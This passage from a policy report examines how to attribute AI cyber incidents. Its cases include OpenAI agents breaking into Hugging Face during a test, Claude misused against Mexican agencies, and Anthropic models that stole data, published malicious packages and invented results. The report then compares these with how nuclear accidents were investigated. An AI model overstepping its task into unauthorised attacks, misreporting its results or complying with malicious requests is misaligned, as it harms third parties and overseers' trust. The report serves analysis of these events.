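On the second question, the attack would not have happened without the agents, since they carried it out. It is harder to say which of OpenAI's choices made the difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In that test, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. If that result is right, the attributable fraction for leaving those protections out is at least 1 − 1/100, or 99%. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and it is unclear which model it used. It had stopped running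 the prototype by 25 July.

The tasks themselves probably also contributed to the attack. ExploitGym included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This fits the investigators' account of how the cheating began, but it does not prove that impossible tasks led to the attack, since hard tasks also kept agents running for longer.

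OpenAI wrote that no human had directed the agents' actions, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read support this. OpenAI had told the agents to break into test software using one specified weakness, and had not asked them to attack anyone else. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company did not publish the exact instructions. OpenAI had chosen to switch off safeguards and had misjudged how well it had isolated the agents, so the incident was arguably a deployment error as well as an unintended model action.

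If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face would still have had the server's name, and might have worked out that the intruder was taking a test. It is hard to know how far it would have got, because its detailed timeline came out after OpenAI's admission and OpenAI contributed to it. If Hugging Face had accused OpenAI publicly, OpenAI could have replied that someone had stolen its credentials or planted the name. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and American investigators could have gone to court for an American company's records, but they would have had no such power over a developer in an uncooperative country. Schneier thought that if the model had been Chinese, the result would have been an international crisis. In that case, governments might have had to decide how to respond before anyone could show them that the intrusion was an accident.

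Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the attribution did not fully meet the working definition of unambiguous. The evidence supports confidence well above 90% on involvement and identity, and comfortably above 66% on cause and intent. But the outsiders known to have reviewed OpenAI's evidence were METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike, all private organisations that OpenAI had brought in. A foreign government that doubted the findings could read three published accounts but could not inspect the transcripts that support the most important conclusions.

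An open-weight model would have made the case much harder mainly if nobody knew who was running it. OpenAI both developed and ran its model, and it had the transcripts because it ran it. A company testing an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept equally good records and come forward with them. Investigators could also have downloaded the model and tried to reproduce the behaviour. METR and Redwood could not do that with OpenAI's prototype, because the company had encrypted it and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it.

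## Misuse, accident or the system's own action

Knowing that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face did not establish what kind of failure it was. Misuse, deployment error and unintended model action describe different parts of an event, so one event can involve all three. In the invented blackout, all three would apply if a hostile group had hidden an instruction to disconnect one power line and the agent had then used the access the worker gave it to disconnect a second line unprompted.

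The choice of emphasis matters because each finding supports a different remedy, at somebody else's expense.

| Finding | Remedy it supports | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Access limits, such as identity checks, filters on requests and bans | Honest users, and developers of open-weight models, who cannot control access |
| Deployment error | Operating rules on isolation, permissions and monitoring | Companies that run or test AI systems |
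| Unintended model action | Limits on development, such as tests before release, pauses in training or a slower pace | Developers and their investors |

A developer that wants to keep training more capable models has a reason to prefer a finding of misuse or accident, and people who want to stop such training have a reason to prefer the finding that the system acted on its own. So it is worth asking who proposed each description of an event and what they stood to gain.

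### Attacks that a person directed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September and traced to spies. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of the findings, a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation.

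Outside security researchers questioned parts of this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own logs. Some researchers also doubted that hackers had got such dependable work from a model that was often unreliable for ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledged in its full report that Claude had overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work.

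These doubts are mostly about how much Claude did, and they don't undermine the finding of misuse. That finding suited Anthropic in some ways, because it put the blame on a foreign state, advertised Claude's abilities, and supported the company's argument that defenders need the same tools. But Anthropic also had to admit that its safeguards had failed, and outsiders might never have learned of Claude's part if the company had said nothing.

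In February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security published research on a breach of Mexican government agencies, in which an unknown hacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and asked it to act as an elite hacker, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that the hacker at first posed as part of a bug bounty programme, in which organisations reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers, and the hacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit counted 195 million stolen records.

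A security start-up like Gambit gains customers from a frightening report, but there is some confirmation of its claims. Anthropic investigated them and banned the accounts involved, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

The hacker intended the harm, but failures in Claude's safeguards and the agencies' security contributed to it. Claude warned the user about malicious intent but then complied. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* reports that the hacker exploited at least 20 security flaws. Misuse can also include unintended actions by the model, as when Claude chose a target unprompted in the attack on Monterrey's water utility.

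The figures of 75% and 80% to 90% measure how much of the work AI did, not how much difference it made. AI can do most of the work in an attack that a person could have carried out without it. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Mexican hacker combined manual techniques with AI automation, which substantially shortened the intrusion. A skilled person working without AI might eventually have breached one agency, but is less likely to have breached nine in two months.

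### Breaches that nobody asked for

The break-ins that Anthropic found in its own security tests are much harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed three cases, and the company reported a fourth in September. In each test, a model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

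- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret, came across a real company with nearly the same name as its target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after identifying the company as real.
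- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task eight times. A fault in the testing software kept the session running, and the model went on to break into a third party's computer.

People gave incompatible accounts of these events. In July, Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which is a finding of deployment error (a harness is the software that surrounds a model). The next day, the headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, blamed the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later reported that the cause was not a model deciding to break out.

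The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views. One entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), describes that breach as a hacker's use of AI. Another, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), calls the test breaches a malfunction due to misconfiguration, which combines two of the three classes.

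Anthropic's July description was convenient for the company. If the fault lay in the test environment, Anthropic could seal the environment better and keep selling the models. The same post listed differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favoured Anthropic. The company was also heading for a stock market flotation, which KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* described in November as possibly the largest ever.

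Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that description. Its July interpretation had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. For the September reassessment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the task history. The copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

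The researchers then edited the transcript and reran the model from partway through. When they added evidence that the internet was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, much as before. A line explicitly stating that the server was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

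The reassessment also suggests that the most reassuring outcome in the July post, the newest model stopping on its own, was lucky. When researchers replayed that moment, the research model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, though it might have stopped later in others.

Anthropic now treats the misconfiguration as the proximate cause and the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as a second failure. Some evidence for the second failure doesn't depend on the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

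Even the second failure has a human decision behind it. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it to accept failure and respect limits. The company released the other version because staff found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake that probably made the model worse behaved. The phrase "the system's own action" is therefore slightly misleading, because someone may still be responsible for an action that nobody asked the model to take.

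The September account is more credible than the July one because it reports experiments and because a company about to sell shares had little to gain from calling its product reckless. The September account was not wholly against Anthropic's interests, though, because the company was arguing for a coordinated industry-wide slowdown and the reassessment cites the incidents in support. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. METR's report of 5 November was on a different subject, the speed of Anthropic's research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

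Anthropic could pursue all three remedies at once. By the end of August it had said that the filters on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. It had also asked outside testers to verify that their environments were sealed and their tasks solvable, and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Governments negotiating an agreement would find it harder than a company does to combine these measures.

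### Measuring one factor's share

The attributable fraction, 1 − P0/P1, measures more exactly how much a factor mattered, where P1 is the probability of the harm with the factor and P0 is the probability without it. If smokers develop lung cancer 20 times as often as otherwise similar non-smokers, then P0/P1 = 1/20, and 95% of the smokers' cases would not have occurred without smoking. Epidemiologists use this fraction to estimate how many deaths a hazard causes, even when doctors cannot tell which patients would have stayed healthy without it.

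Climate scientists apply the same formula to weather. They run a climate model many times with human greenhouse gas emissions and many times without, and count how often each set of runs produces a heatwave as severe as the one that happened. Scientists who studied the 2003 European heatwave concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer, which makes the fraction at least 50%. The fraction depends on how scientists define the event, because emissions usually account for a larger share of the risk of an extreme summer than of a warm one. Similarly, AI could account for little of the risk that someone breaks into one Mexican agency but most of the risk that one person breaks into nine.

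Anthropic's re-runs of the Opus 4.7 incident provide the necessary probabilities. The fractions below are calculated from its results.

| Factor | How often the model went on, with the factor | Without it | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator's note prohibiting access | 69% | 0% | 100% |
| No banner on the real site prohibiting access | 69% | 23% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 in place of the newer Mythos 5.1 | about 83% | about 18% | about 78% |

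These fractions add up to 245%, and the misconfiguration would add another 100%, since Anthropic believes that none of the breaches would have happened in a sealed environment. The total can exceed 100% because, when an event needs several things to go wrong together, removing any one of them prevents it, so each can have a fraction near 100%. Nobody can therefore use these fractions to divide the blame into shares. A developer that says "the misconfiguration was 100% responsible" may be telling the truth while omitting the other causes.

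The figures are also rougher than they look. Anthropic started the re-runs partway through the incident, so the models were continuing an established line of attack. The comparison with Mythos 5.1 covers only one turn, and other AI models graded the results.

### Novices in a laboratory

Investigators cannot replay a disaster caused by a biological weapon, so they would have to take probabilities from experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and chatbots. Staff who assessed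 the results did not know which group a sample came from.

In the main result, chatbots made no detectable difference. Of the 77 people who had them, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who did not have them (6.6%). Because so few people in either group succeeded, the researchers also pooled the evidence from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

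A ratio of 1.4 gives an attributable fraction of 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%. The top of the interval gives 62%, and the bottom gives −35%, which would mean that chatbots hindered people. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, is well inside the interval.

The implications for attribution depend on how an inquiry defines a cause. The researchers put the probability that chatbots helped at all on a typical task at 85.5%, which would comfortably support calling AI a contributing cause. But if someone with a chatbot succeeds at such a task, the estimate implies only about a 29% chance that the person would have failed without it. Even the top of the interval is below the 66% that an accident investigator requires.

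Strictly, the 29% is a minimum. Suppose 28 of 100 people with a chatbot succeeded, and 20 of 100 similar people without one did. At least 8 of the 28, or 29%, succeeded because of the chatbot. But if it also misled 5 people who would have succeeded on their own, only 15 of the 28 would have succeeded anyway, and the other 13, or 46%, succeeded because of it. The group totals are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which one is true.

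No inquiry could apply the 1.4 ratio to an actual attack, because it describes one task and an attacker would have to complete many in sequence. The trial doesn't support multiplying the advantage across tasks, since the same statistical model put the ratio for the whole core sequence at only 1.32. Multiplying it across three tasks would give a ratio of 1.4³, or about 2.7, and a fraction of about 64%. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

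The participants also differed from real attackers. Most were undergraduates who could work on the tasks only during supervised hours. A real attacker might have years of training and need help with one difficult step, or have no training and much more time. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current models could do.

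The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, several times higher than those they observed. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After an attack, a company could therefore cite the main result in its defence while its critics cited the top of the interval. One of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI developers and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main analysis before they knew who had been in which group, which limits how much anyone's preferences could have shaped the result.

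### Evidence that would separate the three

Stored conversations may not be enough to tell misuse from an honest test, because the spies of 2025 and Anthropic's own prompts both gave Claude a false account of its situation. The difference lies in what the people involved knew, so investigators would need contracts or messages showing whether anyone had permission to attack the targets, and records of where the stolen data went. The Mexican hacker kept the data, while Anthropic found its breaches in a review and notified the victims.

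To tell a deployment error from an unintended model action, investigators need re-runs that vary the set-up and the model independently. If every model attacks outsiders in the faulty environment and none does in a correct one, the operator's mistake is a sufficient explanation. If other models stop in the same faulty environment, something about the model under investigation contributed. If that model also attacks outsiders in a correct environment, the mistake was not necessary for the attack, and fixing the environment will not be enough. Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5 fits the last two cases. In its simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

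If a model correctly treats the company in such a simulation as fake, its behaviour may not show what it would do to a real one. This weakness will be hard to remove because investigators can't make the test fully realistic without putting real companies at risk. But they can compare simulated runs with records of what the model did when its targets were real.

Re-running a test also can't settle how careful a model ought to be. In one test, Opus 4.7 was told to attack a company, with no limits on where it could look, and it attacked a real company with nearly the same name. People who accept every number in Anthropic's reassessment could still disagree about whether this was a reasonable mistake or whether a system able to do such damage should first have checked that it had permission. An inquiry can establish that the operator left the network open, that the model ignored signs that its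 target was real, and that nobody intended the harm. Whether a government then places the main failure with the operator or the model will depend partly on what it expects of each, and it would be better to settle those expectations before a disaster.

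## Nuclear accidents: what was known when governments acted

Nuclear accidents, like the ozone treaty, help show whether a clear finding changes what governments do. Chernobyl is the usual example of a clear cause that led quickly to a treaty.

The cause of a nuclear accident can mean its source, the plant that released the radioactive material, or the reason the material escaped. After Chernobyl, governments knew the source within days. Their experts then agreed on the text of two treaties before Soviet scientists had publicly explained the explosion, and that explanation turned out to be partly wrong.

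### How Sweden traced the fallout

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes almost hour by hour what happened in Sweden two days later. At about 10:00 on 28 April, the institute learned that workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, had set off radiation alarms after walking across open ground. Forsmark itself seemed the likely source, so its managers declared an alert and evacuated everyone not needed to run the plant, but they found nothing abnormal in the reactor buildings or chimneys. Other Swedish sites soon reported raised radiation levels, as did Finland and Denmark.

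At 12:15, the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of air filters for detecting nuclear weapons tests. Its scientists analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. By about 13:00 they had concluded that there had been a reactor accident and had listed five Soviet plants where it might have happened.

They could rule out a bomb because of the mixture of isotopes, which are varieties of an element with different atomic masses. Splitting uranium produces many radioactive isotopes that decay at different rates. A bomb makes them in an instant, while a reactor makes them over months or years, so the long-lived ones accumulate. Both bombs and reactors produce caesium-137, but caesium-134 forms in quantity only in material that neutrons have bombarded for a long time, as in a reactor. Six weeks after the accident, the caesium-134 on Swedish ground was about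 0.6 times as radioactive as the caesium-137. Fresh fallout from a bomb would have contained almost no caesium-134.

Ratios can also help to date a release. On 30 April, the radioactivity of iodine-131 on the ground was typically about five times that of caesium-137. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days and caesium-137 every 30 years, so the ratio should have fallen to about 2.5 by 8 May. Scientists who knew the ratio in the reactor when it exploded could calculate the date from a later measurement. But different elements travel differently. The ratio of tellurium-132 to iodine-131 was up to 15 times higher in places where rain had brought down the cloud than in dry places. Two isotopes of one element are safer to compare because they behave alike chemically.

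Investigators had to rule out other sources too. Frigyes Reisch, then a Swedish nuclear inspector, recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that the filters contained no trace of cobalt. The damaged fuel therefore had no stainless steel casing, which suggested it had not come from a ship's reactor. Fighter aircraft also sampled the air at altitudes up to 12 km, partly to exclude the remote possibility that a reactor-powered satellite had fallen to earth.

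Wind calculations narrowed down the location. Every morning, computers at Sweden's weather institute calculated where the air over the country had come from, and that day's results led back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. In *Monitoring the fallout*, Jensen and Lindhe, who worked at the radiation institute, recalled that suspicion first fell on Ignalina, a large plant in Lithuania that was much closer than Chernobyl. Christer Persson, a meteorologist who ran a separate calculation, told the Kyiv Post that his results pointed to the south-western Soviet Union. He could not reach the radiation institute by telephone and had to send a fax.

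That evening the Soviet Union announced the accident and named the plant. Swedish measurements had already shown what kind of accident it was and roughly where it had happened, but not which plant was involved. If the Soviet government had denied everything, satellite photographs of the wrecked building would probably have exposed the denial within days.

### Treaties drafted before the explanation

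On 21 May, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which works with the United Nations on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, called for experts to draft agreements on notification and emergency assistance. It also called for a separate meeting to review the accident.

Experts finished drafting the two conventions before Soviet scientists presented their first published account of the Chernobyl accident. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August. The Soviet scientists presented their account in Vienna ten days later. The IAEA's members adopted the conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

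The texts do not depend on any theory of why the reactor exploded. The notification convention applies to accidents involving any reactor, or other nuclear facilities and materials, if radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government concerned must immediately report the accident and its time and place, then supply further details, including the suspected or established cause, as they become available. The drafters evidently expected governments to give warning before they knew the cause.

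Experts had already settled the wording of the treaties when governments heard the Soviet explanation. Governments adopted the treaties a month later, which could be read as evidence that a clear cause produced them, and the explanation may have reassured some governments. But the measures that did depend on the cause moved much more slowly. A text put to the September session (IAEA, 1986) asked governments only to examine the idea of binding safety standards for reactors, with a view to discussing drafts the following year.

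The notification convention offers a better argument for the importance of clarity. It was meant to prevent late warnings, and everyone knew why the warning about Chernobyl had been late. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that many Western governments were indignant about a delay of nearly three days. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said that his government had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would cross its borders. Whichever account was right, the remedy was a duty to tell others quickly. Governments may need to know the cause of the particular problem they are trying to fix, but not the cause of the whole disaster.

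They could also start from the IAEA's 1984 guidelines on reporting accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft. When reporters asked what difference the new treaty would have made in April, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

The obligation was modest, so it was easier to accept. A government that reported an accident could require others to keep the information confidential. The conference put off proposals to cover nuclear weapons and to lower the threshold for reporting. The five recognised nuclear powers did promise to disclose weapons accidents that threatened their neighbours. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, arguing that Western restrictions on food had been unnecessary and that there was no international mechanism for deciding liability. It still signed both conventions that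 day, along with the United States and 48 other countries. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the notification convention.

### How the explanation changed

After the Vienna meeting, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, spent a week writing a report that became known as INSAG-1. The version given to governments, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), identifies the "human element" as the root cause. According to the report, operators had broken a remarkable number of rules while testing whether a turbine could briefly supply power during a blackout, and features of the reactor had worsened the effects of their errors. INSAG called its conclusions provisional and wrote that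 it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

Six years later, INSAG published a revision, INSAG-7 (*The Chernobyl Accident*, IAEA, 1992), which gives much more weight to the reactor's design, particularly two flaws.

One concerned steam. The water that cooled the core also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up, produce more heat and make more steam. Other effects normally outweighed this one, but not in the state the operators had created that night.

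The other flaw was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. An emergency shutdown with nearly all the rods raised could therefore cause a surge in power, and the rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

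INSAG-1 described the steam problem but not the problem with the rods. INSAG also withdrew or changed several of its charges against the operators.

| What the operators did | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Let the power drop to 30 megawatts | They mishandled the controls | There was apparently no operator error as such |
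| Switched off emergency cooling | This broke the rules | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Disabled an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | That shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Raised too many control rods | This broke the rules | It did, but the operators did not know how dangerous it was |

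The operators could not easily see how many rods they had in reserve, because the equipment that calculated this was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. INSAG-7 shifts much of the blame to the designers and regulators but still severely criticises the operators, especially for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power level.

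INSAG-1 was wrong partly because the Soviet Union had supplied nearly all the evidence. INSAG found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives. Other analysts tried to reproduce the accident from the data released in Vienna. Some found that the steam effect alone could not easily account for the published surge in power, and suggested the control rods as another mechanism. Soviet experts first acknowledged the control rod effect in 1987. Engineers had discovered it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant, and the chief designer had promised changes that he never made.

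Soviet leaders privately had a less one-sided view of the accident than INSAG-1 suggested. The National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* records Shcherbina telling the Politburo, the country's top leadership, that the reactor had serious design flaws but that the staff's mistakes were the main cause. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) concludes that the leaders knew by then that the design was at fault. The Soviet delegation's report in August admitted some flaws but treated human error as the overriding cause, as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

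Soviet repairs revealed more about the accident's cause than the official explanation did. By August 1986, Soviet engineers had required operators to keep every control rod at least partly inserted, which made the graphite effect less dangerous. An outside expert who asked why this rule was necessary might have found the flaw sooner. Examining a developer's emergency changes to its model could be similarly useful after an AI disaster, because the changes may indicate what the developer thinks went wrong, even if its public account blames something else.

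Even INSAG-7 does not settle what started the surge. INSAG thought the rods had probably been decisive but acknowledged that the cause might never be known for certain. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for his part in the accident, disputed the report's account of the cooling water. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but he could still be right about the physics.

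INSAG questioned whether it mattered which flaw had caused the explosion, since several of them could have. It mattered little for repairing the remaining reactors, because engineers could make the rods faster, change the fuel and fit more absorbers to reduce the steam effect. INSAG understood that Soviet engineers had done all of this. Not knowing which flaw to fix is therefore a less serious problem when governments can fix every plausible cause.

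These revisions make it hard to argue that a clear explanation of the accident led to the conventions. In September 1986, experts broadly accepted an account that left out a flaw INSAG later considered probably decisive. Governments had a clear cause only if expert acceptance is enough to make a cause clear, even when the account is partly wrong. The conventions would have been worth signing whether or not the cause counted as clear.

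The timing of binding safety rules gives more support to the idea that clarity matters. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the first treaty to impose general safety duties on countries with nuclear power plants, in 1994, two years after INSAG-7 and eight years after the Chernobyl accident. This is roughly the order we would expect if uncertainty about the cause delays restrictions more than it delays agreements on notification. But negotiators had begun work before INSAG-7 came out, and the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 had removed the government most determined to protect its reactors from outside scrutiny. The convention relies on national reports and review by other governments, without inspections or penalties, so governments did not adopt strict rules even once the cause was clearer.

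### Accidents that did not lead to a treaty

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a cooling fault, mechanical failures and operators' mistakes melted part of a reactor's core on 28 March 1979. The source was never in doubt, and a presidential commission explained the accident within seven months. It found that poor training and confusing procedures had made the operators' mistakes likely. Almost no radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes, the US government reformed its nuclear regulator, and the industry set up its own inspection body.

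After the Three Mile Island accident, foreign governments sent observers, asked for documents and reviewed their own rules. The IAEA later began offering voluntary safety reviews. No treaty followed, probably because the accident had exposed failures that the United States could correct alone. The findings also had little effect in the Soviet Union, where they might have helped most. A clear explanation had been public for more than six years when Chernobyl exploded, but Blix wrote in his foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, including the need for better training and for systematic study of earlier incidents.

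At Fukushima in Japan, a tsunami flooded the plant's backup power supplies on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down. The source was obvious, and Japan reported the accident the same day. Most investigators soon agreed on the immediate cause, though some suspected that the earthquake had damaged equipment before the tsunami arrived. The main dispute was over the underlying cause. TEPCO, the plant's owner, emphasised that the tsunami was larger than anyone had planned for. In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed TEPCO and regulators for failing to prepare for a foreseeable danger.

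The IAEA's members had already responded in September 2011 by endorsing a non-binding action plan that asked countries to reassess their plants and invite outside reviews. The causes were better understood by the time Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require stronger protection against large radioactive releases, including improvements to existing plants. In February 2015, the parties chose a non-binding declaration instead. Opponents of the amendment, including the United States, argued that ratifying it would take years. A clearer account of the flooding seems unlikely to have changed their minds, since they were arguing about the legal form of the remedy and the cost of upgrading old reactors.

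Both of those governments acknowledged their accidents, but the Soviet Union had concealed an earlier one for more than three decades. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium works near Kyshtym in the Ural Mountains, after its cooling system failed. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people from the area. In 1976, the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his account as rubbish. Medvedev and American scientists then found strong evidence of the accident in Soviet ecological papers about plants and animals in contaminated land and lakes. Years earlier, the CIA had received reports of an accident but had not made them public. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted that the explosion had happened.

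Kyshtym led to no international response, which fits the idea that governments need to know the source before they act. But other facts could also explain it. Most of the fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union, so other countries had no victims of their own. The IAEA had legally existed for only two months and had no experience of handling accidents.

Sixty years later, Mayak was again the main suspect. In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that forms in nuclear fuel. The filters contained almost none of the other isotopes that a reactor accident would have released, so scientists suspected a plant that processed used fuel. Wind calculations pointed to the southern Urals. In 2019, an international group led by Olivier Masson combined more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that Mayak was the likely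 source. Russia's state nuclear company denied any accident there, and Russian officials suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite burning up in the atmosphere.

Russia never admitted to the 2017 release, whereas the Soviet Union had admitted the 1986 accident within a day of the Forsmark alarm. Scientists had better instruments and models in 2017, but without access to the Mayak plant, outsiders could only infer what had gone wrong inside it. The notification convention was little help because radiation levels in the rest of Europe were harmless. Russia could argue that even if the release had come from Mayak, it did not affect other countries' safety enough to require a report.

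### What separates Chernobyl from the rest

| Accident | When outsiders knew the source | When they knew the cause | Harm abroad | Admission | Response by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Late 1970s, from indirect evidence | In outline by 1989 | None known | After 32 years | None |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | At once | Within seven months | None | At once | US reforms, then voluntary IAEA reviews |
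| Chernobyl, 1986 | Within days | Partly by August 1986, with a major revision in 1992 | Fallout and food losses across Europe | After two days | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | At once | Flooding soon clear, deeper causes disputed into 2012 | Traces of radiation, with little danger | At once | Non-binding plan within six months |
| Ruthenium, 2017 | Region within weeks, probable site by 2019 | Never established | Traces, harmless | None | None |

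In these cases, governments did not respond more strongly when the cause was clearer. Investigators explained Three Mile Island quickly and thoroughly, but the accident led to no treaty. Chernobyl led to two treaties while the explanation was still incomplete.

Whether governments knew the source better matches how they responded. They responded in some way to all three accidents whose source they knew and which the host country had admitted, and took no joint action on the other two. This could mean that governments must at least know where harm came from, but it could equally mean that they need an admission, since every country in the table that admitted an accident also revealed the source.

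Harm across borders distinguishes Chernobyl from the other four accidents even more clearly. It was the only one that seriously harmed other countries, and the only one that led quickly to a treaty. Two other explanations for the treaty fit about as well. In 1986, no general treaty required a government to warn its neighbours about a reactor accident, and negotiators may have acted because they could easily fill that gap. By 2011, such a treaty existed. Anger at the Soviet Union's silence may also have mattered, since neither the United States nor Japan tried to hide that an accident had happened.

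Governments acted so fast in 1986 partly because the IAEA already existed. It had members on both sides of the Cold War, lawyers who could draft a treaty, and guidelines to adapt. The IAEA may have been necessary for the conventions that followed Chernobyl, but it cannot explain why Fukushima produced none, because it was at least as capable in 2011.

These explanations are hard to separate because fallout tends to make several of them true at once. A large release harms people abroad and also leaves material in their air filters that reveals what happened and roughly where. An attack by an AI agent might cause serious harm abroad while its source remained in dispute. None of these five accidents did, so they cannot show what governments would do in that situation.

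## Disease outbreaks and suspected laboratory leaks

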